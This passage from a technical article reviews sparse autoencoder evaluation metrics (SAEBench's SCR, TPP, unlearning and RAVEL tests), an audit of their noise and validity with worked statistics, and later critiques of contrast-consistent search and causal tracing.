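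Applying the SCR formula to the SHIFT results gives (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. For one widely used SAE on Gemma-2-2B, Chanin measured an average SCR of 0.17 with 10 latents deleted and 0.35 with 500. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the models and datasets differ and SHIFT deleted latents at many places in the model, while SCR uses a single SAE.

### Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)

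SCR needs two labels for every text. TPP works with any dataset that sorts texts into several classes. SAEBench uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five kinds of product. It trains one probe per class, finds the latents that contribute most to each probe, deletes one class's latents at a time, and measures every probe again:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_{i,j} - A_j) - \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_{i,j} - A_j)$$

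$A_j$ is the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after deleting the latents for class $i$. Suppose every probe starts with an accuracy of 0.95. Deleting a class's own latents lowers its probe's accuracy to 0.70, a change of −0.25, and lowers the other probes' accuracy to 0.93, a change of −0.02. The printed formula gives −0.25 − (−0.02) = −0.23. SAEBench reports positive scores for good SAEs, so it evidently reverses the sign and would report 0.23. The score is 0 if nothing is deleted or if the edit harms all five probes equally.

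SAEBench's formula averages the changes in probe accuracy, whereas the 2024 paper's formula used the largest changes. Averaging makes the score less sensitive to one extreme result, but it can hide an overlap between two particular concepts. If deleting the attorney latents lowers the accountant probe's accuracy by 0.20 and leaves the other three probes unchanged, the average side effect is only 0.05.

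TPP has no erasure baseline either, although the probes' labels would be enough to fit LEACE for each class. SCR and TPP also failed several checks in Chanin's audit, so a small difference between two SAEs on either score is weak evidence that one is better.

### Deleting a latent or turning it down

SCR and TPP set latents to zero. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, found that SAEs may help least with this kind of edit. They suppressed concepts such as news topics and emotions in two language models by editing either the models' own neurons or SAE latents. Their main score, which resembles TPP, is the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts.

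Full masking sets every neuron or latent that responds strongly to the target to zero. The method that Fereidouni and colleagues introduced, APP, turns each one down according to how likely its current value is to come from the target concept:

$$x' = (1 - \pi)\,x, \qquad \pi = \frac{f_{\text{target}}(x)}{\sum_c f_c(x)}$$

The density $f_c(x)$ measures how common the value $x$ is in text with concept $c$. If a value has a density of 0.3 for the target concept and 0.1 for each of three others, $\pi$ is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and APP halves the value. APP leaves values far from the target's usual range unchanged.

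With APP, the SAE scored better than the neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. With full masking, it did so in only 19 of 40, about chance. Many latents respond to several concepts, which probably explains the difference. Full masking deletes a shared latent, which harms every concept that depends on it, while APP turns it down selectively and can spare some of them. In one test on parts of speech, all four classes shared about 18% of their most active latents, compared with about 38% of their most active neurons.

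Fereidouni and colleagues count a concept as erased when the model stops giving the right answer for it. LEACE has the stricter goal of preventing any linear classifier from finding the concept afterwards. A model can give wrong answers about a topic that is still easy to detect in its activations. Fereidouni and colleagues compared APP with four other ways of suppressing neurons or latents, but not with INLP or LEACE. Their results therefore show that SAE latents are often better units to suppress than neurons, but not that suppressing latents is the best way to erase a concept.

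### Unlearning dangerous biology

The SAEBench unlearning test removes knowledge from a running model instead of information from a classifier. It uses WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology:

1. Measure how often each latent fires on biology text and on ordinary Wikipedia text.
2. Discard latents that fire too often on Wikipedia, and keep the 10 or 20 that fire most often on the biology text.
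3. Whenever one of these latents fires, clamp it to a large negative value.
4. Test the model on WMDP-bio and on four unrelated subjects: US history, geography, computer science and human aging.

SAEBench uses only questions that the intact model answers correctly in every ordering of the options, so accuracy starts at 1. It tries several settings, keeps those with accuracy above 0.99 on the unrelated subjects, and takes the lowest accuracy on dangerous biology among them. If one setting lowers accuracy to 0.40 on biology and 0.97 on the other subjects, while another lowers it to 0.75 on biology and 0.995 on the others, only the second qualifies and the result is 0.75.

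The limit on side effects is strict for the subjects it covers, but they don't include ordinary biology, so an edit that made the model forget all of biology could score very well. The test also measures only whether the model answers incorrectly while the edit is active. Clamping a latent to a negative value pushes the activation in the opposite direction, which may disrupt the model's answers without removing what it knows.

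SAEBench uses this score to compare SAEs with each other. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) had compared the underlying method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, a non-SAE method that fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on dangerous text. Clamping a single biology latent made the model fail some questions with few side effects. Clamping many latents to cover more topics caused side effects similar to those of fine-tuning or worse. Setting latents to zero was ineffective, so SAE unlearning depended on clamping them to disruptive negative values.

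Unlearning scores depend heavily on where in the model the SAE sits. Karvonen and colleagues found that the public Gemma Scope SAEs scored near zero at the latest layers they tested, regardless of dictionary size. Their main model, Gemma-2-2B, performed well enough on only one of the existing unlearning question sets for that set to be usable. The unlearning score therefore comes from one subject and may not predict how well an SAE would remove knowledge of another.

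### Changing one fact with RAVEL

In RAVEL, the fact-editing test that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, a good edit would make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. SAEBench does this by moving information from one city's activation to another's:

1. Run the SAE on the activation for "Paris" and on the activation for "Tokyo".
2. Train a mask that decides which latents carry the country. For those latents, replace the Paris values with the Tokyo values.
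3. Decode the result, put it back into the model in place of the Paris activation, and let the model complete sentences about Paris.

SAEBench computes the RAVEL score, which it calls disentanglement, by averaging a cause score (how often the intended fact changes) and an isolation score (how often the other facts stay the same). An edit that changes a city's country to the intended one 70% of the time and leaves its language and continent unchanged 90% of the time scores 0.80. SAEBench tests three facts about cities and three about Nobel Prize winners, including the winners' field and country of birth.

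SAEBench trains the mask on 7,000 labeled examples, half for changing the intended fact and half for preserving the others. The SAE's directions stay fixed, so RAVEL tests whether some set of latents separates the facts. A person looking for those latents by their descriptions might well do worse than the trained mask.

SAEBench compares this with a supervised skyline, multitask distributed alignment search, which scores 0.87. That method learns its own directions from the same kind of examples, so it isn't restricted to directions that an SAE found. Chanin measured an average of 0.706 for the same Gemma-2-2B SAE whose SCR was so low. Doing nothing scores about 0.5, so the SAE covered a little over half the distance from there to the skyline. Its cause score was 0.676, which implies an isolation score of about 0.74. The edit therefore failed to make about a third of the intended changes and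 altered about a quarter of the facts it should have preserved.

The skyline had more parameters to train, and Karvonen and colleagues trained it for ten passes over the data, compared with two for the mask. This extra training may explain some of the gap. They left the SAE's reconstruction error out of this test because adding it back often lowered the score by about 0.02.

SAEs came closer to a skyline in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, which studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store". Makelov, Lange and Nanda found that some SAEs could edit one attribute of a sentence about as effectively as directions computed from labels. These SAEs were trained only on sentences of this kind, while Gemma Scope SAEs have to represent everything in general text. Training an SAE for one task may make the edit much easier, but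 it gives up much of the appeal of a dictionary that can serve many tasks.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), extends this kind of comparison to several tasks, including arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, the indirect-object sentences and RAVEL. Its causal variable localization track tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate step of a computation, and its other track tests whether a method can find which of the model's components perform a task.

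In two-digit addition, for example, the intermediate step can be whether to carry a one. The sum 17 + 25 = 42 needs a carry, while 12 + 25 = 37 doesn't. A researcher takes the features that supposedly represent the carry, copies their values from the first sum into the second, and lets the model finish. If the features are right, the model should answer 47. Any other answer means the features missed part of the carry or included something else.

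Distributed alignment search, the supervised method behind the RAVEL skyline, performed best overall. SAE features did no better than neurons (here, the individual numbers in the model's activations). The comparison with neurons is more damaging for SAEs than the one with alignment search, because neurons require no dictionary.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with SHIFT, where SAE latents easily beat neurons, because the two comparisons had different constraints. SHIFT limited both methods to 55 units, and a person had to be able to read them. In MIB, a trained mask can select any number of neurons, and nobody has to understand them. An SAE is more likely to help when someone has to inspect a short list of units and decide which ones to remove. When labeled examples of the variable are available and nobody needs to read the features, alignment search is the method to beat.

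## How reliable the benchmark scores are

Suppose one SAE scores 0.17 on spurious correlation removal (SCR) and another scores 0.19. The second SAE may be better, the gap may be due to chance, or SCR may measure something other than quality. A score is reliable if the same SAE gets the same score every time, discriminating if different SAEs get different scores, and valid if better SAEs score higher.

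A score can be reliable and discriminating without being valid. Suppose three SAEs have true qualities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, but score 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 on a test, varying by no more than 0.01 between runs. The scores are repeatable and far apart, but they rank the SAEs in reverse order. Such an error is hard to notice on a real language model, because nobody knows the true quality of any SAE.

Chanin's May 2026 audit tests SAEBench for each of these properties separately. It covers sparse probing, its later 113-dataset version, SCR, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), automated interpretability and RAVEL. Chanin left out unlearning because it needs a chat model, and absorption because it diagnoses one flaw instead of measuring overall quality.

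### Scoring the same SAE five times

Karvonen and colleagues required every SAEBench metric to be deterministic so that other teams could reproduce the scores. Fixing the random seed makes a score repeatable, but the score still depends on which seed was chosen. For example, the seed determines which latents the automated interpretability test samples, so a different seed would give a different score. To measure this variation, Chanin ran each test five times with different seeds on one public Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents.

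The spread of those five scores shows how large a gap between two SAEs must be before it means anything. Suppose a researcher scores two equally good SAEs once each, and a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The difference between the two scores has a variance of $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$, so its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If the researcher knew $\sigma$ exactly, chance would produce a gap larger than $1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2}$, or about $2.77\sigma$, only 5% of the time. But five runs give only an estimate, $s$. The t-distribution with four degrees of freedom allows for this uncertainty by replacing 1.96 with 2.776:

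$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

SCR top-10, the score after deleting ten latents, had a standard deviation of 0.008. The smallest trustworthy difference between two single runs is therefore 3.93 × 0.008, or about 0.031, so the gap between 0.17 and 0.19 is too small to trust. TPP top-50 had a standard deviation of 0.021, so its smallest trustworthy difference is about 0.083. The average TPP score was only 0.094, so with one run of each, an SAE would have to score almost twice as high as an average one before we could conclude that it was better.

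| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest trustworthy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

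Chanin treats 10 deletions as the standard setting for SCR and TPP, but the main SAEBench results use 20. With 20 deletions, TPP averaged 0.045 with a standard deviation of 0.016, so the smallest trustworthy difference is about 0.063, which is larger than the average score.

Researchers can lower the threshold by averaging several runs. With $S$ runs of each SAE, it becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{2S-2} \times s\sqrt{2/S}$$

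where $t_{2S-2}$ is the 95% value of the t-distribution with $2S-2$ degrees of freedom. This gives 2.27$s$ for three runs and 1.46$s$ for five. (The audit prints this formula but gives the results as 1.6$s$ and 1.0$s$, which are the values without the factor $\sqrt{2}$.) Five runs of each SAE would lower the TPP top-50 threshold from 0.083 to about 0.031.

The thresholds also depend on the SAE. Chanin repeated the measurements on three more SAEs, including one for GPT-2 and one for Llama 3.1 8B, and writes that the noise varies by up to a factor of about two, but his detailed results show much larger differences for some scores. The standard deviation of TPP top-50 was 0.003 on the Llama SAE and 0.025 on a smaller Gemma SAE. On the GPT-2 SAE, the threshold for SCR top-500 would be about 0.24, above the average score of 0.22. Measuring the noise on the SAEs being compared is therefore more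 reliable than taking a threshold from the table.

These thresholds account only for noise in the test. Retraining an SAE of the same design from a different seed would also change its score. A gap above the threshold can show that one SAE outscores another, but comparing two designs requires training several SAEs of each.

### Scores that fall during training

An SAE should improve as it trains, so a good metric should generally rise. Chanin trained four SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, with an average of either 50 or 100 active latents per token. He saved 28 checkpoints of each SAE and ran the tests on every checkpoint.

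SCR and TPP with 500 deletions fell during training for all four SAEs, while reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretability and the overall RAVEL score improved. Taken at face value, the drops in SCR and TPP mean that training made the SAEs worse. TPP also fell with 50 or 100 deletions, but rose with ten or fewer.

This result matters less for 500 deletions than for smaller numbers. Karvonen and colleagues had already noted that the differences between designs held from 5 to 50 deletions but not at 500, which they considered too many latents for a person to analyse. But SCR top-10 also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Over the 1.4 billion tokens used to estimate these slopes, the steeper one is a drop of about 0.09, or three times the smallest trustworthy difference. With 20 deletions, the setting SAEBench emphasizes, the slopes for the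 same SAEs were −0.065 and −0.070.

A metric may be right even when its score falls during training. As a BatchTopK SAE trains, it may spread a concept such as gender over more latents, which would make the concept harder to delete even as reconstruction improves. The audit assumes that overall quality rises during training, and no independent measure exists to check that assumption on a real language model.

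### Telling similar SAEs apart

The four SAEs in the training test differed a lot, and most of the metrics could distinguish them to some extent. Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the random variation between checkpoints of the same SAE. A ratio of 1 would mean that the SAEs differed no more than checkpoints from one training run. The ratio was about 14 for mean squared error, 5.4 to 6.6 for probing on the 113 datasets, 4.2 for the original probing with one latent, 2.6 for RAVEL, and 1.8 for automated interpretability.

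SAE developers usually compare designs that differ much less. To test this case, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used. He trained each variant from three seeds, for 300 million tokens, and split the variance of each score into three parts:

$$\text{variant share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

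$V_{\text{variant}}$ is the variance between the averages of the four variants, $V_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance between seeds of the same variant, and $V_{\text{checkpoint}}$ is the variance between checkpoints of the same training run. For SCR top-10, the variant accounted for 9% of the variance, the seed for 45% and the checkpoint for 46%. If someone trained each variant once and picked the one with the highest SCR, their choice would depend more on the seed than on the variant.

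In simulations of pure noise, the variant share exceeded 20% in fewer than one trial in 1,000. Only seven of the 34 scores had a variant share above 20% (the 34 include the same metric at several settings). Three of the seven (mean squared error, explained variance and cosine similarity) measure reconstruction in slightly different ways. The other four are the share of latents that ever fire, probing on the 113 datasets with one latent, the same probing with five latents, and RAVEL.

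The evidence for RAVEL is weaker than the simulation suggests, because the simulation treated every checkpoint as independent even though checkpoints from one training run share a seed. The seed accounted for 26% of the variance in RAVEL. With three seeds per variant, seed differences alone would make the variants appear to explain about 9% of the variance (26% ÷ 3). The observed share was 25%, about three times as large, but a standard analysis of variance would require about four times. Probing on the 113 datasets passes this stricter test, with shares eight to ten times as large as seeds alone would produce.

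The metrics also differed on which of the similar SAEs was best. Chanin compared the metrics' rankings using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores give the same order, −1 when they give opposite orders and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation between pairs of metrics averaged 0.44 for the four very different SAEs but only 0.08 for the four similar ones. Some of these differences may be legitimate, because the similar SAEs may have been equally good at most of the tasks. In that case, a metric that didn't separate them would be correct.

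### SynthSAEBench

To test validity, researchers need SAEs whose true quality they can compute. *SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, provides artificial activations for this purpose. Each activation is a sum of known directions:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i\, d_i + b$$

The direction $d_i$ belongs to feature $i$, the strength $c_i$ is zero unless that feature is present, and $b$ is a fixed bias. An activation has only 768 numbers, so the 16,384 directions have to overlap. On average, about 34 features are present at once. The most common feature would occur in up to 40% of activations, and the rarest in 0.05%.

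Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. Each tree has one general feature at the top, four more specific features below it, 16 below those and 64 at the bottom. A feature can occur only when the one above it does, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and at most one of the four features under the same parent can occur at a time. Added correlations make other features tend to occur together. The SAE trains only on the activations, without access to the directions.

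The benchmark scores an SAE in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the directions match as closely as possible, and then averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. Three pairs with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 would have an MCC of 0.7. F1 instead measures whether latents fire at the right times. Suppose a latent fires on 100 activations, 80 of which contain its feature, and the feature occurs in 160 activations altogether. Its precision is 80/100 = 0.8 and its recall is 80/160 = 0.5, so its F1 is

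$$\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 + 0.5} \approx 0.62$$

If an SAE's directions are right but its latents fire too often, it will have a high MCC and a low F1.

The recommended SAEs have 4,096 latents, so even a perfect one could represent only a quarter of the features. Matryoshka SAEs were the best SAEs, with an F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The SAEs did worse even though every feature was a linear direction, as SAE researchers assume.

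The artificial data also show that reconstruction error isn't a valid measure on its own, although it was the most discriminating score in the audit. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time, each time choosing the one whose direction best explains what remains of the activation. These SAEs reconstructed the activations best but had poor MCC and F1 scores. When the researchers made the features overlap more, the reconstructions improved but the latents matched the true features less well.

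### Whether better SAEs score higher

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this artificial data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. He built versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP in which the concepts were known features or combinations of them. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real language, so he couldn't test their validity. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and MCC for features common enough that a 4,096-latent SAE should learn them.

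| Test | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for one feature (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing for a combination of features (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 deleted) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 deleted) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Sparse probing tracks the true quality of SAEs fairly well. With 16 latents, it can identify a bad SAE but can hardly distinguish between good ones, since almost every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

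SCR correlates positively with quality when ten latents are deleted, but strongly negatively when 500 are. Chanin also scored an oracle, an artificial SAE whose latents are exactly the first 4,096 true features. Even with ten deletions, the oracle had a lower SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, so a developer who maximized SCR would move away from the perfect dictionary.

The number of deletions may explain the reversal, though the audit doesn't test this. In the oracle, an unwanted feature has one latent, and the features below it in its tree have at most 84 more. If the test deletes 500 latents, at least 415 of them belong to something else, and losing them may damage the concept the classifier is supposed to use. The same number of deletions would do less damage to a worse SAE that spreads the unwanted feature over hundreds of latents, because more of the deleted latents would belong to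 that feature.

TPP top-10 was unrelated to MCC and had a correlation of −0.69 with F1. TPP top-500 had a correlation of 0.60 with MCC, but this is one of the settings where the score fell during training. As a negative control, Chanin included features too rare for the SAE to learn, on which a valid score should show no correlation with MCC. TPP had a correlation of 0.42 on these features with ten deletions, which was higher than on features the SAE should have learned.

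He also damaged a real Gemma Scope SAE by shuffling its latents' directions, and tested it again. The probing and automated interpretability scores stayed within noise of the originals, but SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290. Probing and automated interpretability tests would therefore miss a defect that makes an SAE useless for editing. The RAVEL score is below the 0.5 expected from leaving the model alone, probably because the scrambled reconstruction disrupted the model's answers.

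TPP's score fell by 0.042 when the SAE was damaged, from 0.046 to 0.004. By Chanin's formula, the fall would have to exceed 0.066 to be trustworthy, because TPP had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs on the intact SAE. Chanin still counts TPP among the tests that detected the damage.

### Why probing on 113 datasets did best

Chanin recommends the 113-dataset version as the most reliable metric in the suite. He credits two changes, many more tasks and more careful probe fitting. The original test's 35 tasks come from only five datasets. If a random choice makes one biography task easier, it may make the other biography tasks easier too, so the errors don't cancel out. If errors are independent across datasets, the standard deviation of an average over $n$ datasets is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so going from 5 to 113 datasets would reduce the noise by a factor of about 4.8. On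 the main SAE, the standard deviation with one latent fell from 0.009 to 0.001, a larger drop than that factor would explain, although the smaller number is rounded.

The other change is that the newer test uses cross-validation to choose the strength of the penalty on large probe weights for each task, fitting the probe on part of the training data and checking it on the rest. A fixed penalty can suit some tasks and SAEs better than others, which affects their scores for reasons unrelated to the latents.

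Even this version has limits. In the comparison of similar Matryoshka SAEs, it passed the 20% level with 1 and 5 latents but not with 2, 10 or 16. An SAE with random weights and matched sparsity scored 0.745 on it, while the real SAE scored 0.881, so more than half of the scale is unused. The evidence that probing is valid comes from the artificial tasks, not from the 113 datasets, and a probe can solve a few of those datasets from text length.

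### What remains of the Matryoshka SAE's lead

Karvonen and colleagues ranked the Matryoshka SAE first on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. The audit recommends against using SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs, which removes two of those five results.

The SCR lead is probably too large to be noise from the test. Karvonen and colleagues put it at 30% to 40%. The main SAE in the audit averaged 0.26 with 20 deletions, and a 30% lead on that score would be about 0.08, well above the threshold of about 0.03. However, the audit showed that this lead is only weak evidence that the Matryoshka SAE is better at removing correlations. It didn't show that the Matryoshka SAE is worse, because SCR still had a positive correlation with true quality at 20 deletions on the artificial data. The TPP lead has less support, because TPP is very noisy with 20 deletions and was unrelated to MCC at the nearest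 setting tested.

The absorption result still holds, because the gap was large and follows directly from how Matryoshka training works, but the audit didn't test the absorption metric. The RAVEL lead also holds, because RAVEL's overall score had little noise and detected the damaged SAE, though its validity on a real model is untested.

The lead on sparse probing holds up, but it is small. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that probing scores fell within a narrow range and barely distinguished the designs. With one latent, the setting they emphasize, single runs must also differ by about 0.035 for the original test to tell them apart.

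Without the SCR results, the claim that the Matryoshka SAE's advantage grows with dictionary size loses most of its support. The remaining evidence is that absorption worsened less with size for the Matryoshka SAE than for the other designs.

A developer who worries about general latents with unexplained gaps still has good reason to choose a Matryoshka SAE. Its higher MCC and F1 scores on *SynthSAEBench* add some support, and it kept its lead in most variations of the artificial data, including those with weaker correlations and deeper trees. However, none of the published variations removed the trees entirely, which would have been the fairest test of a design built for hierarchies.

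### How much weight the audit can bear

The audit's only author, Chanin, helped build SAEBench, including its absorption metric, and created SynthSAEBench with Garriga-Alonso. This makes his criticism of SCR and TPP more credible in one way, because he had no obvious reason to discredit a suite he worked on. But he left his own metric out of the audit, and he judged the others against artificial data he had helped design. His code and SAEs are public, so other researchers can repeat the tests. His scores for one Gemma SAE were within 0.012 of the published SAEBench scores, except on SCR top-500, where the gap was 0.042.

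The noise measurements cover three families of language models and are the strongest part of the audit. The training tests used only layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and the four very different SAEs had one training seed each. If the training tests gave different results on another model, the case against SCR would rest mainly on artificial data.

Those data assume that every feature is a linear direction, which may be false for some concepts in real models. Nobody knows how many features a real model has, how often they occur together or how deep their hierarchies go, so the designers had to guess these values. The argument that the data are realistic is also partly circular. SynthSAEBench cites the Matryoshka SAE's strong results on SAEBench as one of the patterns it reproduces, and the audit then uses SynthSAEBench to judge SAEBench.

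When Chanin changed the guesses about how often features occur or how much their strengths vary, the correlation between SCR top-10 and MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. He takes this as evidence that SCR is unreliable. But each variation had only one set of tasks and five trained SAEs, few enough for a rank correlation to vary widely by chance. TPP's correlations were higher on these variations than in the main test, at 0.65 to 0.77, but those figures include the damaged SAEs and the oracle, which are easier to rank.

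Several kinds of test provide strong, consistent evidence against TPP and against SCR with 50 or more deletions. The evidence against SCR with 10 or 20 deletions is more mixed. At ten deletions, SCR tracked MCC almost as well as single-latent probing did, and the four very different SAEs were easier to tell apart on SCR than on RAVEL, which Chanin recommends. However, SCR gave the oracle a mediocre score and fell as ordinary BatchTopK SAEs trained. Researchers could still report it to describe what happens when they delete a few latents, but they shouldn't use it to choose a design.

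The machine learning conference ICML lists Chanin's audit for 2026, and the audit's abstract includes the same advice against SCR and TPP. As of early October 2026, there seems to be no published reply from the SAEBench team and no revised version of the two metrics. The team had added the 113-dataset test before the audit, so SAEBench users can switch to the better probing score without new software.

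## Checks that would have caught overstated results early

Chanin published his audit 18 months after SCR appeared, but part of it was running the same test with five different seeds, which anyone could have done in the first week. Interpretability research has many delays like this. For any claim that later looked overstated, we can ask which check exposed it, whether that check was available at the time, and how much work it would have taken. Three well-known cases don't involve SAEs.

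### Contrast-consistent search

A language model can write something false even when its activations contain the right answer, for instance because it is imitating a common misconception. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to read the answer from the activations without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works like this:

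1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activation for each text. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, so that the final word alone doesn't separate them.
3. Train a linear probe that turns an activation into a probability of being true. Call its outputs for the two texts $p^+$ and $p^-$, and minimize
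$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$
4. Answer "yes" if the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ is above 0.5.

The left-hand term penalizes the probe when its probabilities for a statement and its negation don't add up to 1. The other term discourages it from giving both a probability near 0.5. If the probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 for both gives 0.25. Burns and colleagues argued that truth satisfies these conditions and that few other features in a language model would.

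CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, with their answers balanced between the two options, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS therefore seemed to resist misleading prompts, but most of the other models weren't misled in the first place. According to a footnote, correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt, not the wrong answers, may have caused the drop.

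The paper already included the comparison that later proved most damaging. Burns and colleagues also took the difference between the two activations in each pair, ran PCA on these differences, and classified questions by the top component. This method ignores the consistency conditions, yet it scored 70.1%. Its improvement over the 50% expected from guessing was 95% as large as that of CCS. They welcomed this result because it suggested that truth is a salient feature that many methods can find, but it could equally have suggested that the new loss function contributed very little.

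Burns and colleagues did not compare CCS with a random probe. Fabien Roger did in March 2023, in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He found that probes initialized as in CCS but left untrained averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. This is partly because Burns and colleagues used the test labels to decide whether to flip each probe's answers. They did this because a probe that gets every answer backwards can have just as low a loss as one that gets them all right. If one random probe is right 75% of the time and another 25%, their average is 50%, but flipping the second probe's answers raises the average to 75%. One of the CCS authors replied that future work should use the random baseline, but that going from 75% to 95% cuts the errors by a factor of five, which is a fair defence of CCS on those datasets.

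Roger's other main experiment was less conclusive. He trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones, and accuracy barely fell. The probes could all be detecting the same feature rather than 20 different candidates for the model's beliefs. If all true statements had the activation $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ and all false ones $(-1, -1, \dots, -1)$, every coordinate would be a perfect probe even though there was only one feature.

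### What CCS finds when something else is more prominent

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) challenged the central claim that few features satisfy the consistency conditions by proving that every yes-or-no property of a question does. Suppose a probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can compute such a property from real activations, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice.

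"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" added the word "Banana" to the end of half its film review prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. Without the extra words, CCS, PCA and a clustering method could all detect whether a review was positive from the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. With them, all three fell to chance. PCA and clustering separated the prompts by the added word instead, and so did CCS on many of its 50 random seeds, often with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels still detected sentiment well, so the activations still contained that information.

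To do this, the CCS probe has to use a direction that depends on the extra word and the answer together. The subtraction in step 2 doesn't remove such a direction. Detecting "Banana" alone wouldn't work, because the word appears in both texts of a pair, and outputs of 1 and 1 would give a loss of 2.

Real datasets don't end in random words, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested a more natural distraction. They inserted a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, and the unsupervised methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned model, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion. In a subtler version, the prompt showed that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. CCS then predicted Alice's answers about companies on almost half of the random seeds, while PCA and clustering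 mostly stayed accurate. Farquhar and colleagues note that their probes may not track Alice's beliefs. In the version with the explicit opinion, the probe could just be detecting whether the word in her sentence matches the word at the end.

These checks were all possible in December 2022, but the random probe appeared 3 months later and the banana test 12 months later. The random probe needs no training, and the banana test needs one more pass of the same reviews through the model.

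Some of the original idea has survived, but not the argument that logical consistency singles out a model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think contrast pairs may still be useful, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) found that probes, including some trained without labels, can generalize from easy questions to hard ones and from truthful examples to untruthful ones. Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote CCS as an eigenvalue problem, the kind of problem PCA also solves, and got similar accuracy.

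### Causal tracing and where to edit a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduces causal tracing, a method meant to find where a model stores a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. The method runs the model on a sentence about the Space Needle and records every activation. It then runs the sentence again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle". Finally, it restores one recorded activation at a time in the noisy run and measures how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

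Restoring activations in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, had a large effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that the feed-forward blocks there store facts, and they built ROME, an editing method that rewrites the weights of one such block. The edits worked, on average best around the location that tracing had identified, which seemed to confirm the theory.

Eleven months later, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether the two results agree for individual facts. They traced each fact, edited it at different layers, and found that tracing gave almost no indication of which layer was best to edit. They then designed several variants of the editing task, some closer to what tracing does. Only one variant showed any relation to the tracing results, and even there the choice of layer predicted success far better than tracing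 did.

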